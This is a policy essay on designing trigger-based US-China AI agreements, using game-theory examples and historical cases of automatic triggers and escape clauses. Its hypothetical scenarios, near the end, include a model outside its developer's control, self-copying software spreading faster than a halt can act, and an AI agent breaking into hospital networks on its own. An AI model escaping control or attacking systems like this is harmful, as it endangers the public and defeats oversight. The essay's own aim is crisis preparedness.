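A trigger can give states a further reason to hurry. Suppose the leader in AI is at 80 on an agreed scale, the follower is at 65, and everybody must stop once anyone reaches 100. The gap on that day would become permanent, so the follower would try to close it beforehand and the leader would try to widen it. Both would also stock up on chips in case the agreement later collapsed. If the scale is wrong by a few points, they may race past the dangerous level without knowing it.

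Setting the line well below the feared level helps with the measurement error but not with the race. Duties that grow step by step, like the AI Futures Project's adjustable compute shares, would help more with the race because no single day would lock in everyone's position. The parties could also let the follower continue up to 100 while the leader waits, but the leader would object.

### Once somebody is ahead

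The leading state and the follower value the same trigger differently. A freeze preserves the leader's advantage, while a common ceiling lets the follower catch up. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, which probably rules out a freeze. The remaining option is a common ceiling, which would require the American government to accept losing its lead if American companies were still ahead.

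Suppose that being ahead is worth 4 to the leader and costs the follower 4. Under a ceiling that removes the gap, the limits cost the leader 2 + 4, or 6, while the follower comes out ahead by 2. A government with an even chance of being in either position expects a cost of 2, as in the original example, so it still signs above 3%. As it becomes surer of leading, it asks for more evidence of danger:

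| Government's chance of being ahead | Cost it expects from the limits | Signs if it puts the danger above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3% |
| 75% | 4 | 8% |
| 100% | 6 | 16% |

A government that is sure it will be behind will sign whatever the level of danger. It would gain even from a false alarm, so the leading state would have reason to distrust any alarm that government raised. Positions therefore harden once states know who is ahead, so it is better to sign while the outcome is uncertain. After the Chinese company DeepSeek's breakthrough, Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, carried a similar argument that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because it preserves the balance of power.

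It may already be late for rivals to sign in advance. American companies have the strongest models, so Washington probably thinks its chance of being ahead is above 50%. But a lead of months can disappear, and the leader could also offer something in return, such as a share of the benefits from its most advanced systems. In the example, a side payment worth 4 would make a state that is certain of its lead willing to sign at 3% again.

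### Is restraint rational?

The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

Other analysts are less hopeful. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. Both tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first looks larger than the risk. When the risk looks larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses a one-round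 model of the United States and China in which cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other.

The numbers used so far can reproduce most of this disagreement. Suppose each state either races or holds back. A state that holds back loses 2, and a state that races alone takes 4 from the other. If either state races, both face the danger.

| Estimate of the danger | What each state prefers | Name of the game |
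|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | Both racing rather than both holding back | Deadlock |
| 20–60% | Both holding back, but would race if the other held back | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 60% | To hold back, provided the other does | Trust dilemma |

Mutual restraint can therefore last without penalties only in the bottom row, and even there each state races if it expects the other to. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* also allows for the case in the top row, at very low levels of perceived danger. The middle row resembles what the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* calls the "suicide region", where both governments know the technology is unsafe but fear the other getting it first. Each shares the risk with its rival but would keep the benefits of the lead for itself. If the lead were worth 8 rather than 4, the middle row would extend to certain disaster. Trump's talk of winning suggests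 that Washington values the lead highly.

However, these models mostly treat the perceived danger as fixed, though an alarm should change it. If an indicator with the assumed error rates fires, a government that initially put the probability of danger at 20% should raise its estimate to about 67%. That moves it to the bottom row, where Martin and Kelly's conclusion holds if each side trusts the other to stop. A government that started at 5% should move to about 30%. It would then want both countries to stop, but would gain by cheating.

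So the 3% needed to sign is lower than the roughly 16% needed to comply willingly. Governments that start above about 16% would keep their promise as long as their rival did. Those between 3% and 16% would sign sincerely but then be tempted to break their promise, so the conditional agreement needs penalties to keep these sceptics compliant.

### Waiting for a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), published by the British policy institute Chatham House, argues that the United States and China may not sign anything serious until a disaster happens, because both currently have too much to gain from competing. A crisis could briefly weaken the usual vetoes. The 2008 financial crisis, for example, led governments to adopt a working trigger. Regulators began scoring the world's largest banks, and a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically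 faces closer supervision and must hold more capital.

But crises don't reliably lead to agreements. Wilkinson and colleagues find that the response to the 2008 financial crisis worked because the crisis hurt all the major economies at once, experts understood its cause, and institutions with the necessary authority already existed. COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by official counts but led to few lasting international rules or institutions, partly because governments disputed its origins and blamed each other. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in a day but led to few international rules because no institution had jurisdiction.

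An AI disaster could easily resemble these two cases more than the banking crisis. Investigators might struggle to prove that an AI caused it, and the Chinese government could treat an accident at an American company as evidence of American carelessness rather than a shared danger. The disaster might also be too large to learn from.

Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, reply that building guardrails before a disaster almost always costs less than making repairs afterwards. They propose that willing countries, such as Britain, India and Japan, start building an international AI agency without waiting for the United States and China. Such a group could develop tests and train inspectors, though it couldn't limit the companies that matter most.

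An opening for agreement can also come without a disaster. Leicht notes in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the naval race after the First World War stopped only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. This still supports the view that good arguments aren't enough until political incentives change.

In practice, the crisis thesis and early commitment lead to much of the same work. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties in advance, agree on unacceptable risks and define the conditions for emergency powers. They point out that an American-led draft on HFCs existed years before governments were ready to adopt the Kigali Amendment. An unsigned draft would save months of work on the wording, but governments would still have to sign and ratify it during a crisis, when each would know much more about who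 stood to lose. Governments should therefore try to sign before a crisis and keep the unsigned draft as a fallback.

### Permission for everything below the line

People who want limits now have a different objection, which is that a trigger legitimises everything that happens before it fires. A company can answer any critic by saying its model is below the threshold, and a government can postpone domestic rules because the treaty doesn't yet require them. Similarly, in climate policy, governments accepted in 2009 that warming should stay below 2°C, then made pledges that, according to Barrett and Dannenberg, virtually guaranteed missing that target.

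The objection is strongest when both governments would have accepted immediate limits. If each put the danger at 70%, both would face an expected loss of 2.58 under a trigger, compared with 2 under immediate limits. In that case, negotiators should not settle for a trigger just because it is easier to win support for. But if one government put the danger at 5%, it would not accept immediate limits, and refusing the trigger would mean having no limits.

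Negotiators can also reduce the harm through drafting. The treaty could state that a model below the line is not presumed safe and that any country may regulate more strictly at home. Reporting and inspection could begin on the day the treaty takes effect, so that some obligations apply before the trigger is met. A company could still advertise that it complies with the treaty, but it could not credibly argue that governments had already judged its model acceptable.

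## What happens when a trigger fires and a state objects?

A government can sign a trigger-based treaty in good faith and still object when the trigger fires. It may believe the reading is wrong. Even if it accepts the reading, keeping the promise may no longer be in its interest.

### Rational to make, irrational to keep

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who made the idea famous in 1977, used a flood plain as an example. A government doesn't want anyone to build there, so it announces that it will never pay for dikes. People build anyway because they expect that once the houses are standing, the government will find it better to protect them than to let them flood. Announcing the policy made sense, but carrying it out later would not, and people who foresee this ignore the announcement from the start.

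The same could happen with AI. In the earlier treaty example, a government that puts the danger at 10%, and doesn't know who will be ahead, gains by signing. When the indicator fires, its estimate rises to 47%, so avoiding a possible loss of 10 is now worth 4.7. It will gladly comply if it has fallen behind, but if it is ahead, it loses 2 plus its lead of 4 under a common ceiling, a total of 6, so complying leaves it 1.3 worse off. It made no mistake when it signed, and its values haven't changed. A penalty of more than 1.3 would keep it in the agreement, but another country would have to be able to impose it on the country with the best AI.

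### Why a costly way out can help

An escape clause lets a party suspend an obligation under stated conditions, usually in return for a concession. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) argues that such a clause can make an agreement last longer. Governments that sign a trade deal can't foresee how hard their own industries will later press for protection. The clause lets a government in trouble openly raise a trade barrier for a while if it makes a concession, such as lowering another barrier. Its partners tolerate this because they may want to do the same one day. The government makes the concession willingly to keep its reputation, so the institution only has to check that it has done so.

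An escape clause works only if its price is neither too low nor too high. Suppose a government loses 2 by complying in an ordinary year, 9 by complying in a bad year, and 7 by leaving the agreement for good. Without an escape clause, it leaves in the first bad year. If the price of escape is 1, it escapes every year and the agreement achieves nothing. If the price is 8, it still leaves in the first bad year. At any price between 2 and 7, it complies in ordinary years, pays to escape in bad ones, and then returns to compliance.

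Rosendorff and Milner also expect escape clauses to make agreements easier to conclude. Governments bargain harder over terms that will bind them for a long time, and an escape clause lowers the stakes. An end date also lowers them. In *The Continent of International Law*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos found that most agreements in a random sample had a finite duration, including just over half of environmental agreements and more than 80% of economic ones. According to *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, states use end dates more when they face more uncertainty and are more averse to risk. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* adds that states may plan to renegotiate once experience shows who gains from an agreement.

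The trade model applies only partly to AI. It assumes two identical countries, and a year of extra tariffs does little lasting harm, whereas a country that escaped an AI limit for a year could finish a model whose effects nobody could reverse. It would also most want to escape just after an alarm. Rosendorff and Milner note that the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles had no such escape clause. An AI treaty could have one, but the clause should release a government from only part of a limit. An end date also has a weakness, because a reluctant government can wait it out if the trigger fires near the end.

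### American deficit targets

Domestic budgets provide the longest record of automatic triggers that politicians later regretted. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of December 1985 set annual ceilings for the US federal deficit, from $171.9 billion in fiscal year 1986 down to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit exceeded the ceiling, the president had to cut spending across the board, a procedure called sequestration. From 1987, this applied only if the excess was more than $10 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) describes the act's escape clauses for war and recession, and its exemptions for Social Security and many other programmes.

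The trigger fired for three of the first five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration Procedures Under the 1985 Balanced Budget Act*.

| Fiscal year | Automatic cut | Response | Deficit target | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $11.7 billion | Congress kept it | $171.9 billion | $221.2 billion |
| 1988 | $20.0 billion | Congress cancelled it after two months, as part of a budget deal | $144 billion | $155.1 billion |
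| 1990 | $16.1 billion | Congress reduced it to about $4.6 billion | $100 billion | $220.4 billion |

The Supreme Court struck down the mechanism behind the first cut in July 1986, but the cut held because Congress voted for it again. The Court had ruled that the official who triggered the cut could not direct the president, because that official answered to Congress. The law had capped the size of the cut, and the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Origins of the Sequester* suggests that members accepted it because they had known the amount when they passed the law.

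Later cuts were larger and less predictable. In 1987 Congress postponed the deadline for a balanced budget by two years, which raised the 1988 deficit target from $108 billion to $144 billion. The trigger also depended on a forecast made at one point in the year, so the government could meet a target by selling assets or delaying payments. For 1990 the White House budget office forecast a deficit of $116 billion, little more than half the actual deficit.

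The expected shortfall for 1991 was over $100 billion, which would have required cutting non-exempt programmes by about half. Congress and President George H. W. Bush replaced the targets with caps on annual spending and a rule that new tax cuts and benefits must be offset elsewhere in the budget. The Bipartisan Policy Center credits the threatened cuts with forcing this deal, which it thinks helped to balance the budget in the late 1990s. Phil Gramm, who co-wrote the law, said its purpose was "to have the threat of the sequester force compromise and action". By that standard the law partly worked. The 1988 deal also saved an estimated $34 billion that year, more than the cut it replaced. An AI trigger could push two governments into a better agreement in the same way, but only if they could negotiate faster than the danger grew.

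### Six days of flight delays

The automatic spending cuts that Congress set up in 2011 took effect on 1 March 2013, after a two-month postponement, and came to $85.3 billion. *2013 Sequestration* (2014), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that seven agencies put more than 770,000 employees on unpaid leave for one to seven days. Agencies softened the effect by moving money around and delaying contracts, but most of the cuts went ahead.

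Air traffic control was an exception. Controllers began taking unpaid days on 21 April, which delayed about 3–4% of flights. The Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)* reports that the Senate passed a remedy unanimously on 25 April, the House followed the next day, and the agency had ended the unpaid leave by 27 April. The new law let the agency move up to $253 million into operations, mostly from airport grants. That was about 0.3% of the national cut, and the size of the national cut didn't change. The Senate Budget Committee asked at the time whether cuts to air traffic control, like cuts to meat inspection, affected the public so visibly that politicians felt they had to act.

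Congress raised the 2020 caps on annual spending by $90 billion for defence and $78 billion for other programmes. It usually paired such increases with an extension of other automatic cuts into later years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2019). Treaty negotiators should watch for this trade, in which a party gets relief now in return for restraint after its current leaders have left office.

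### Two Medicare cuts

Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, has had one automatic cut that almost never took effect and another that lasted. The one that lasted came from a 2011 law, which limits the reduction in Medicare payments to 2%. Congress suspended it for nearly two years during the pandemic but has otherwise kept it, and has extended it through fiscal year 2032, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare and Budget Sequestration*.

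Under a 1997 formula for Medicare doctors' fees, if spending on doctors exceeded a target, later fees were reduced to recover the difference. The formula cut fees by 4.8% in 2002. From 2003 to April 2014, Congress passed 17 laws to override further cuts, and some of those laws lasted only a month, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015) shows.

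Each override made the next one more likely. The formula originally limited cuts to 7% a year, but from 2006 each override specified that the following year's fees would be calculated as if the override had never happened, so the postponed cuts piled up. The cut due in January 2012 was 27.4%. Brookings' *Three cheers for logrolling* (2015) notes that most observers understood such cuts would never happen. Congress repealed the formula in April 2015, which averted a 21% cut (*SGR Repealed In Historic Bipartisan Agreement*, 2015).

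Congress took so long partly because official budget forecasts had to assume that the cuts would take place, which made repeal look expensive even though nobody expected the cuts to happen. An AI limit could run into a similar problem if governments kept waiving each tightening step and adding it to the next. The limit would become stricter on paper each year but less believable. After a waiver, the parties should restart from a step they can carry out.

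### When the largest members break the rule

Countries that share the euro agreed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of national income. If a country exceeded the limit, the European Commission could recommend a series of steps ending in fines, but the Council of finance ministers had to approve each step. The Commission began proceedings against Germany in November 2002 and France in April 2003 (*The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact*). These were the euro area's largest economies and, as the IMF (2004) points out, had been the main force behind the currency.

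On 25 November 2003 the ministers voted on whether to move both countries to the next stage, the last before fines. Each country could vote on the other's case but not on its own. The proposal didn't get the required majority. The ministers then put both procedures on hold in return for promises to correct the deficits. The European Central Bank warned that putting them on hold could undermine the rules' credibility.

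The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the European Court of Justice annulled the ministers' decision to put the procedures on hold. But the *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004) also held that failing to reach a majority was not a decision anyone could challenge. The ministers could therefore have stayed within the rules by failing to agree instead of formally adopting a pause. Daniel Gros, director of a Brussels research institute, told VOA that the Council still had "the last word" on fines. In March 2005 the ministers agreed to reform the pact, giving governments more room to exceed the limit.

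In 2011 the EU reversed the voting rule on fines for euro countries, so that a fine recommended by the Commission takes effect unless a large majority of governments rejects it. In 2016, after Spain and Portugal had failed to correct their deficits, the Commission recommended fines of zero. The trigger still depended on the Commission to propose a fine, and the Commission faced much of the same political pressure as the governments.

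### Naval escalator clauses

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, Britain and Japan. France and Italy hadn't accepted those limits, and Britain worried about what they would build. Under Article 21, the escalator clause, a party that thought construction by an outsider threatened its security could exceed its own limit. It had to tell the other parties how much it would add and why, and they could then make a proportionate increase in the same type of ship. Britain used the clause in 1936 to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers it would otherwise have had to scrap.

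Japan refused to join the next treaty, which the United States, Britain and France signed in March 1936. The treaty capped battleships at 35,000 tons and their guns at 14 inches. If Japan or Italy hadn't accepted the gun limit by April 1937, it would rise automatically to 16 inches. Japan didn't accept, so the limit rose, and the Americans fitted 16-inch guns to their new battleships. The trigger fired too late to protect the British, who needed ships sooner and kept the 14-inch guns they had already ordered.

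The treaty also had a broader escalator clause. In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan to confirm that it wasn't building battleships above the limit. Japan declined to answer, and they took its refusal as grounds to act. In June they agreed on a new cap of 45,000 tons. Japan had in fact already started building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

The escalator clauses kept the remaining parties in the agreement and replaced a broken limit with a higher one, so the treaty didn't collapse at the first breach. The new cap lasted until war began in September 1939. But each use of a clause permitted more weapons. A country could regain some security by matching a rival's battleship, but matching a rival's dangerous AI model may only add a second source of danger. An AI escalator clause would therefore suit limits meant to preserve a balance between countries better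 than limits on capabilities that threaten both sides.

### Sanctions that returned without a vote

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran suspended UN sanctions and included a "snapback" procedure for restoring them. If a participant notified the Security Council that Iran was seriously breaking the deal, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a veto, which can normally block sanctions, could instead ensure their return.

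The United States tried to use this procedure in August 2020, two years after President Trump pulled out of the deal. The clause didn't settle who was entitled to invoke it. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected that a country that had left the deal no longer could, and the sanctions didn't return.

Britain, France and Germany were still participants. Iran had begun to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, after the American withdrawal. The deal capped uranium enrichment at 3.67%, and by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. The three governments sent their notification on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their power to do so expired. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its stockpile and resumed talks with Washington, but Iran's response did not satisfy them. On 26 September Russia and China proposed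 a six-month delay, which failed by nine votes to four. The sanctions returned the next day, New York time.

Russia and China called the snapback legally void. In October they joined Iran in declaring that the resolution behind the deal had expired on schedule and that the Council's role had ended with it. They also opposed reviving the UN committee and expert panel that had monitored the sanctions. The European Union restored its own measures within days, so the snapback had real effects. But Iran didn't return to the deal's limits, and in November it ended a September arrangement for resuming inspections.

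No veto could stop the snapback, so it did what its drafters could reasonably have hoped for, but it couldn't make unwilling governments carry out the sanctions. The European governments also took six years to use it, partly because they thought the threat was more useful than the sanctions, and they acted only when their power to trigger it was about to expire. An expiry date can therefore force a decision, but the decision may come late.

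### Why some triggers held

| Trigger | Result | What it took to stop it | Who bore the cost | Was there a smaller step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US deficit cut, 1986 | Held | A new law | Many programmes | Yes, the law capped it |
| US deficit cuts, 1988 and 1990 | Congress replaced or reduced them | A new law | Many programmes, more heavily | Only by changing the law |
| Air traffic cuts, 2013 | Ended within a week | A new law | Air travellers | Yes, moving money |
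| Medicare's 2% cut | Held, apart from a pause | A new law | Hospitals and doctors, lightly | It was already small |
| Medicare's fee formula | Applied once | A new law | Doctors, heavily | Not after 2006 |
| EU deficit procedure, 2003 | Failed | Too few votes to proceed | Two large governments | Yes, but it also needed votes |
| Naval escalator, 1938 | Worked, by loosening the limit | Nobody could veto it | All three navies | Yes, a higher cap |
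| Iran snapback, 2025 | Returned, but some states reject it | A Council vote with no veto | Iran | Yes, an extension on conditions |

The European procedure was the only one that needed new votes to proceed, and it failed at its first serious test. But making the cuts the default wasn't enough in Washington, because Congress could still cancel them by itself. A default protects a rule best when the people who could override it disagree. If a treaty required both American and Chinese consent to lift a limit, the two governments' rivalry would help keep the limit in place.

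The size and concentration of the cuts probably explain most of the American results. Congress tolerated small cuts spread over many people and reversed those that caused obvious trouble or fell heavily on one group. An AI limit would be more like the doctors' fee formula than the 2% cut, because it would fall on a few rich companies that could calculate their losses, while the public wouldn't see the disaster it had avoided. Negotiators can't spread the cost very widely, but they can make the first step small and state its size in the treaty, as in 1986.

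The possibility that others would respond in kind mattered mainly in the naval treaties. A country gained little from exceeding its limit if the others could expand their navies by the same proportion. France and Germany faced no similar restraint, because other countries wouldn't have benefited from running larger deficits themselves.

These cases don't prove any of this, because there are only a few of them, several factors usually changed together, and the fiscal cases involve legislatures rather than rival states.

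### If the leading state objects

Suppose the indicator fires because of an American company's model, and Washington objects. China can't fine the United States, just as Portugal couldn't have fined Germany. It can resume its own AI development, but in the numerical example that threat falls short by 1.3, because the leading government already prefers no agreement to a common ceiling. China could strengthen the threat by withholding rare-earth minerals, which many American manufacturers depend on, but it might do that for its own reasons, and Washington would resent it.

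Reducing what states lose by complying looks more promising. A short freeze lets the leader keep its lead, so the leader loses only 2 from the freeze, well below the 4.7 it gains. The follower would have been behind without an agreement anyway, so it also loses 2. Both therefore do better with a freeze than with no agreement. Each would still gain by cheating if the other stopped, so inspectors would have to be in place. China wouldn't accept a permanent freeze, but it might accept 90 days while the two governments settled what came next. The treaty would also need to specify what happens by default on day 91, or the leader could delay the talks to keep its advantage.

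The objection might also be honest, since the government in the example sees only a 47% chance that the alarm is true and so thinks it is probably false. Testers from both countries could repeat the measurement during the freeze and report by a fixed date. The limit should apply while they work. In the European procedure, the dispute came first and the penalty never followed, so a government had good reason to prolong the argument.

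An escape clause could cover a narrow need, such as finishing a model that defends power grids against cyberattack, but it should never cover the capability that fired the trigger. The conditions for using the clause should lower the risk rather than just penalize the country that invokes it. A government might have to admit extra inspectors and devote an equal amount of computing power to safety research. An Opinio Juris symposium on treaty flexibility (2013) warns that a clause that is too easy to use invites abuse, while one that is too demanding may lead to widespread violations if complying becomes unexpectedly burdensome.

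### Leaving with notice

A state that can't get an exemption can still withdraw. Withdrawal ends all of a state's obligations under a treaty, whereas opting out of a single amendment, as some shipping and health rules allow, leaves the rest in place. Arms control treaties usually let a state withdraw after a notice period if it judges for itself that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The United States gave six months' notice in December 2001 that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, and lawfully left in June 2002. The next day, Russia said it was no longer bound by START II, a separate treaty on nuclear warheads.

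A treaty can legally bind an unwilling state only for the length of its withdrawal notice period. If a trigger imposes a 12-month pause but a party can leave on three months' notice, that party has in effect promised to pause for only three months. A longer notice period strengthens the trigger but makes states less willing to sign the treaty. One compromise would be to require six months' notice in normal times, with a rule that notice given after a trigger fires can't take effect until the scheduled pause ends.

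States can also use the notice period to prepare. Japan gave two years' notice in December 1934 that it was leaving the Washington Naval Treaty and spent much of that time designing the *Yamato*. A government leaving an AI treaty could similarly buy chips and plan a training run while still obeying the limit. Inspections should continue until the last day so that the other parties know what the departing state is preparing.

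In 1993 North Korea gave the required three months' notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it needed only one more day. The other parties have never agreed on whether its withdrawal was valid. A treaty could close this loophole by making a government that suspends its notice restart the full notice period.

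Domestic law could slow a withdrawal further. American presidents have left several treaties without asking Congress. But if Congress had written the limit on AI companies into a statute, the companies would remain bound after a president left the treaty, until Congress repealed the law. The Medicare record shows that Congress may be quite willing to repeal such a law, but it would at least have to hold a vote.

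## What would a complete agreement look like?

Suppose the United States and China signed an agreement with four levels of obligation: notification, joint testing, limits on specified kinds of AI development, and a temporary halt. Nobody has proposed this agreement, and its numbers are placeholders to illustrate how the parts affect one another.

The US and Chinese governments would run the agreement themselves, through a joint team of testers with one head from each country. An international body could settle disputes more easily, but the US government doesn't want one. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

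### The four levels

| | Notification | Joint testing | Development limits | Temporary halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Planned training compute, incidents | Compute, electricity use, incidents | Three signs, listed below | The same three signs, loss of control |
| Trigger | A run of 10²⁵ operations, or a listed incident | A run of 10²⁶ operations, a listed incident, or records that don't match | Any two signs | All three signs, or a model outside its developer's control |
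| Who declares it | The developer's government | Either government | The joint team | The joint team |
| If they disagree | The other government can demand an explanation, then a test | The test goes ahead | Limits apply during a retest | The halt applies for 14 days during a retest |
| Deadline | 30 days before a run, 72 hours after an incident | Access in 24 hours, results in 21 days | In force in 7 days, for 90 days | In force in 72 hours, for 90 days |
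| Permitted escape | Hold back technical details for 14 days | Postpone one visit a year by 14 days | Finish one named defensive model | Keep existing defensive systems running |
| Cost of the escape | A joint test follows automatically | No release or further training meanwhile | Extra inspectors, and equal compute for safety research | Inspectors on site throughout |

The upper two levels depend on these signs:

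- A model passes a joint test for a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon.
- Testers defeat the developer's safeguards within 100 hours, or the safeguards fail in a confirmed incident.
- The length of task that the best models can finish has grown at least fivefold in six months. At the recent rate it would grow about threefold.

If anyone withholds a reading, it counts as positive. The limits bar every company in both countries from training with more compute than the largest run already completed, and from using models less than nine months old for AI research. A halt stops all training above the notification line. If the heads of the joint team disagree, third-country testers approved beforehand by both governments repeat the measurement, and their result is final. Each government may force only one disputed halt a year.

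The list covers three kinds of incident: a model gives substantial help with a weapon of mass destruction, somebody steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model. It comes from *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), which recommends escalating these incidents immediately, even if nobody has confirmed any harm. A developer can see that its weights have been stolen but can't see what the thieves do with them. California's law, by contrast, counts such a theft as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The US-China channel has no definition of an incident yet, though American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. The agreement could also copy the principle in the EU's code of practice that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (described in *Frontier Safety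 Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025).

The limits last 90 days because a longer first period might drive the leader out. In the earlier numerical example, an alarm makes complying worth 4.7 to a leader that had put the danger at 10%. The leader loses 2 by complying, plus the value of whatever part of its lead the follower closes. The whole lead is worth 4. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. If the follower moves at full speed while the leader stands still, it closes three of those seven months in 90 days, and the leader loses about 3.7 in total. With a fixed 180-day limit, the leader would lose 5.4, so it would refuse. But if a second, independent test is also positive, the leader's estimate of the danger rises to about 88%, and a longer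 limit becomes worth accepting. All this assumes the time is enough to deal with the danger.

### Steady progress

Suppose AI keeps improving at its recent pace. Developers report their large runs, and the notification line falls as algorithms improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) suggests lowering a compute threshold when a model uses less compute to match the previous best on a broad set of tests. If efficiency triples every year and the treaty sets a floor of 10²³ operations, the line reaches the floor in just over four years, and the two governments must then ratify a new range.

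In the second year, a model passes the biological test, but testers can't defeat its safeguards. That is only one sign, so development continues. Months later, another company's model also passes, and testers break its safeguards in a day. The limits begin within a week, giving every developer a reason to want that company's safeguards repaired, which is roughly what an if-then commitment is supposed to achieve.

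Beijing would object to the second sign. Anyone who downloads a published model can remove its safeguards, so the many Chinese models with published weights would almost always test positive. The rule is defensible because a published model is harder to control, but the burden would fall mostly on China.

The agreement could also miss slow change. Task length could grow about 100-fold in two years without ever growing fivefold in six months, so the third sign would never appear. Gomez and colleagues found a similar gap in incident rules. OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, some 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but no single conversation would trigger a report. Gomez and colleagues would instead watch for abnormal changes in the rate of harm, as banks do with fraud losses. Companies would first have to agree on definitions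 and share data continuously. Domestic law can probably handle harm to users, but people could lose control over important decisions just as gradually, and nothing in the agreement would detect it.

### A jump within months

Now suppose a new training method makes capabilities double every two months. The joint team gets access within a day and reports 21 days later, and the limits begin a week after that. Capabilities grow by about 40% in those 29 days, so the pass mark must be set at roughly 70% of the feared level. The dangerous-capability test and the growth measure both come back positive. The limits then apply even if the safeguards look sound, which is sensible because nobody has had long to test the safeguards.

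This works only if the testers know about the model. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. After another such advance, a model that would have needed 5 × 10²⁵ operations could need only 7 × 10²⁴, which is below the notification line. Its developer could use it for months before any joint test. The EU's code partly addresses this by making developers estimate when they might pass the highest risk tier. Testers could use these estimates to decide where to be, but the dates would be wrong if a model surprised its developer.

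A halt is also of limited use once a model has escaped. The 72-hour deadline is very fast for a government, but software that can copy itself could spread in much less time. Stopping new training runs would not affect copies already running elsewhere.

### A disputed incident

In the third case, an AI agent breaks into hospital networks in several countries. The US government says that a Chinese company's model acted on its own, and the Chinese government blames criminals who used a copy of the model. The agreement's timetable comes from MIRI's draft treaty, which gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain. The US government finds the explanation inadequate and orders a joint test.

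In MIRI's draft, Beijing could use its veto on the executive council to block a short-notice inspection. Under this agreement, either government can order one alone. MIRI's cap of 20 inspections a year in each country would prevent harassment, and an approved list of inspectors would stop the host from rejecting them one by one. An incident can trigger limits only if another sign is present, so a fabricated incident would cause trouble for the Chinese company for a few weeks but wouldn't stop its training runs.

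The design is weakest at establishing an incident's cause. Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten incidents, of which five reached the highest level, two led to an alert and three dropped out. One of those three was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. If the hospital attackers ran a published model on rented servers in a third country, the Chinese company might have no logs to show. Chatham House recommends joint investigations to avoid another dispute like the one over COVID-19's origins, but two governments that suspect each other may still interpret the same logs differently.

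If the agent belonged to a military programme, the test probably wouldn't happen. Neither government would let the other's inspectors into a military site, and a refusal would count as only one positive sign. Beijing could then continue under the agreement, and Washington would still be suspicious.

### What must be ready beforehand

A halt in 72 hours requires officials who already have the power to order it and know whom to call. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find out what governments need. The method doesn't start from the most likely threat, and Britain's experience shows why. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations didn't account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19.

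Their method has three steps. In this case, a capability is something a government can do, such as cutting off a model's computing power.

1. Planners collect varied scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. For each class they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations.
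2. They rate every capability against every scenario. They ask whether it applies, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also rate how much it would help and what harm it would do.
3. They apply a decision rule to the ratings. A government might choose capabilities that help in many scenarios without serious side effects, or insure only against the worst cases.

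A small team tested the method on 13 of 65 capabilities. It judged that governments would usually need to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance. In loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 were indispensable at once. If each of 12 capabilities had an independent 95% chance of working, there would be only a 54% chance that all of them worked. At 99% each, that chance would be 89%. A government that had prepared most of what it needed might therefore still fail.

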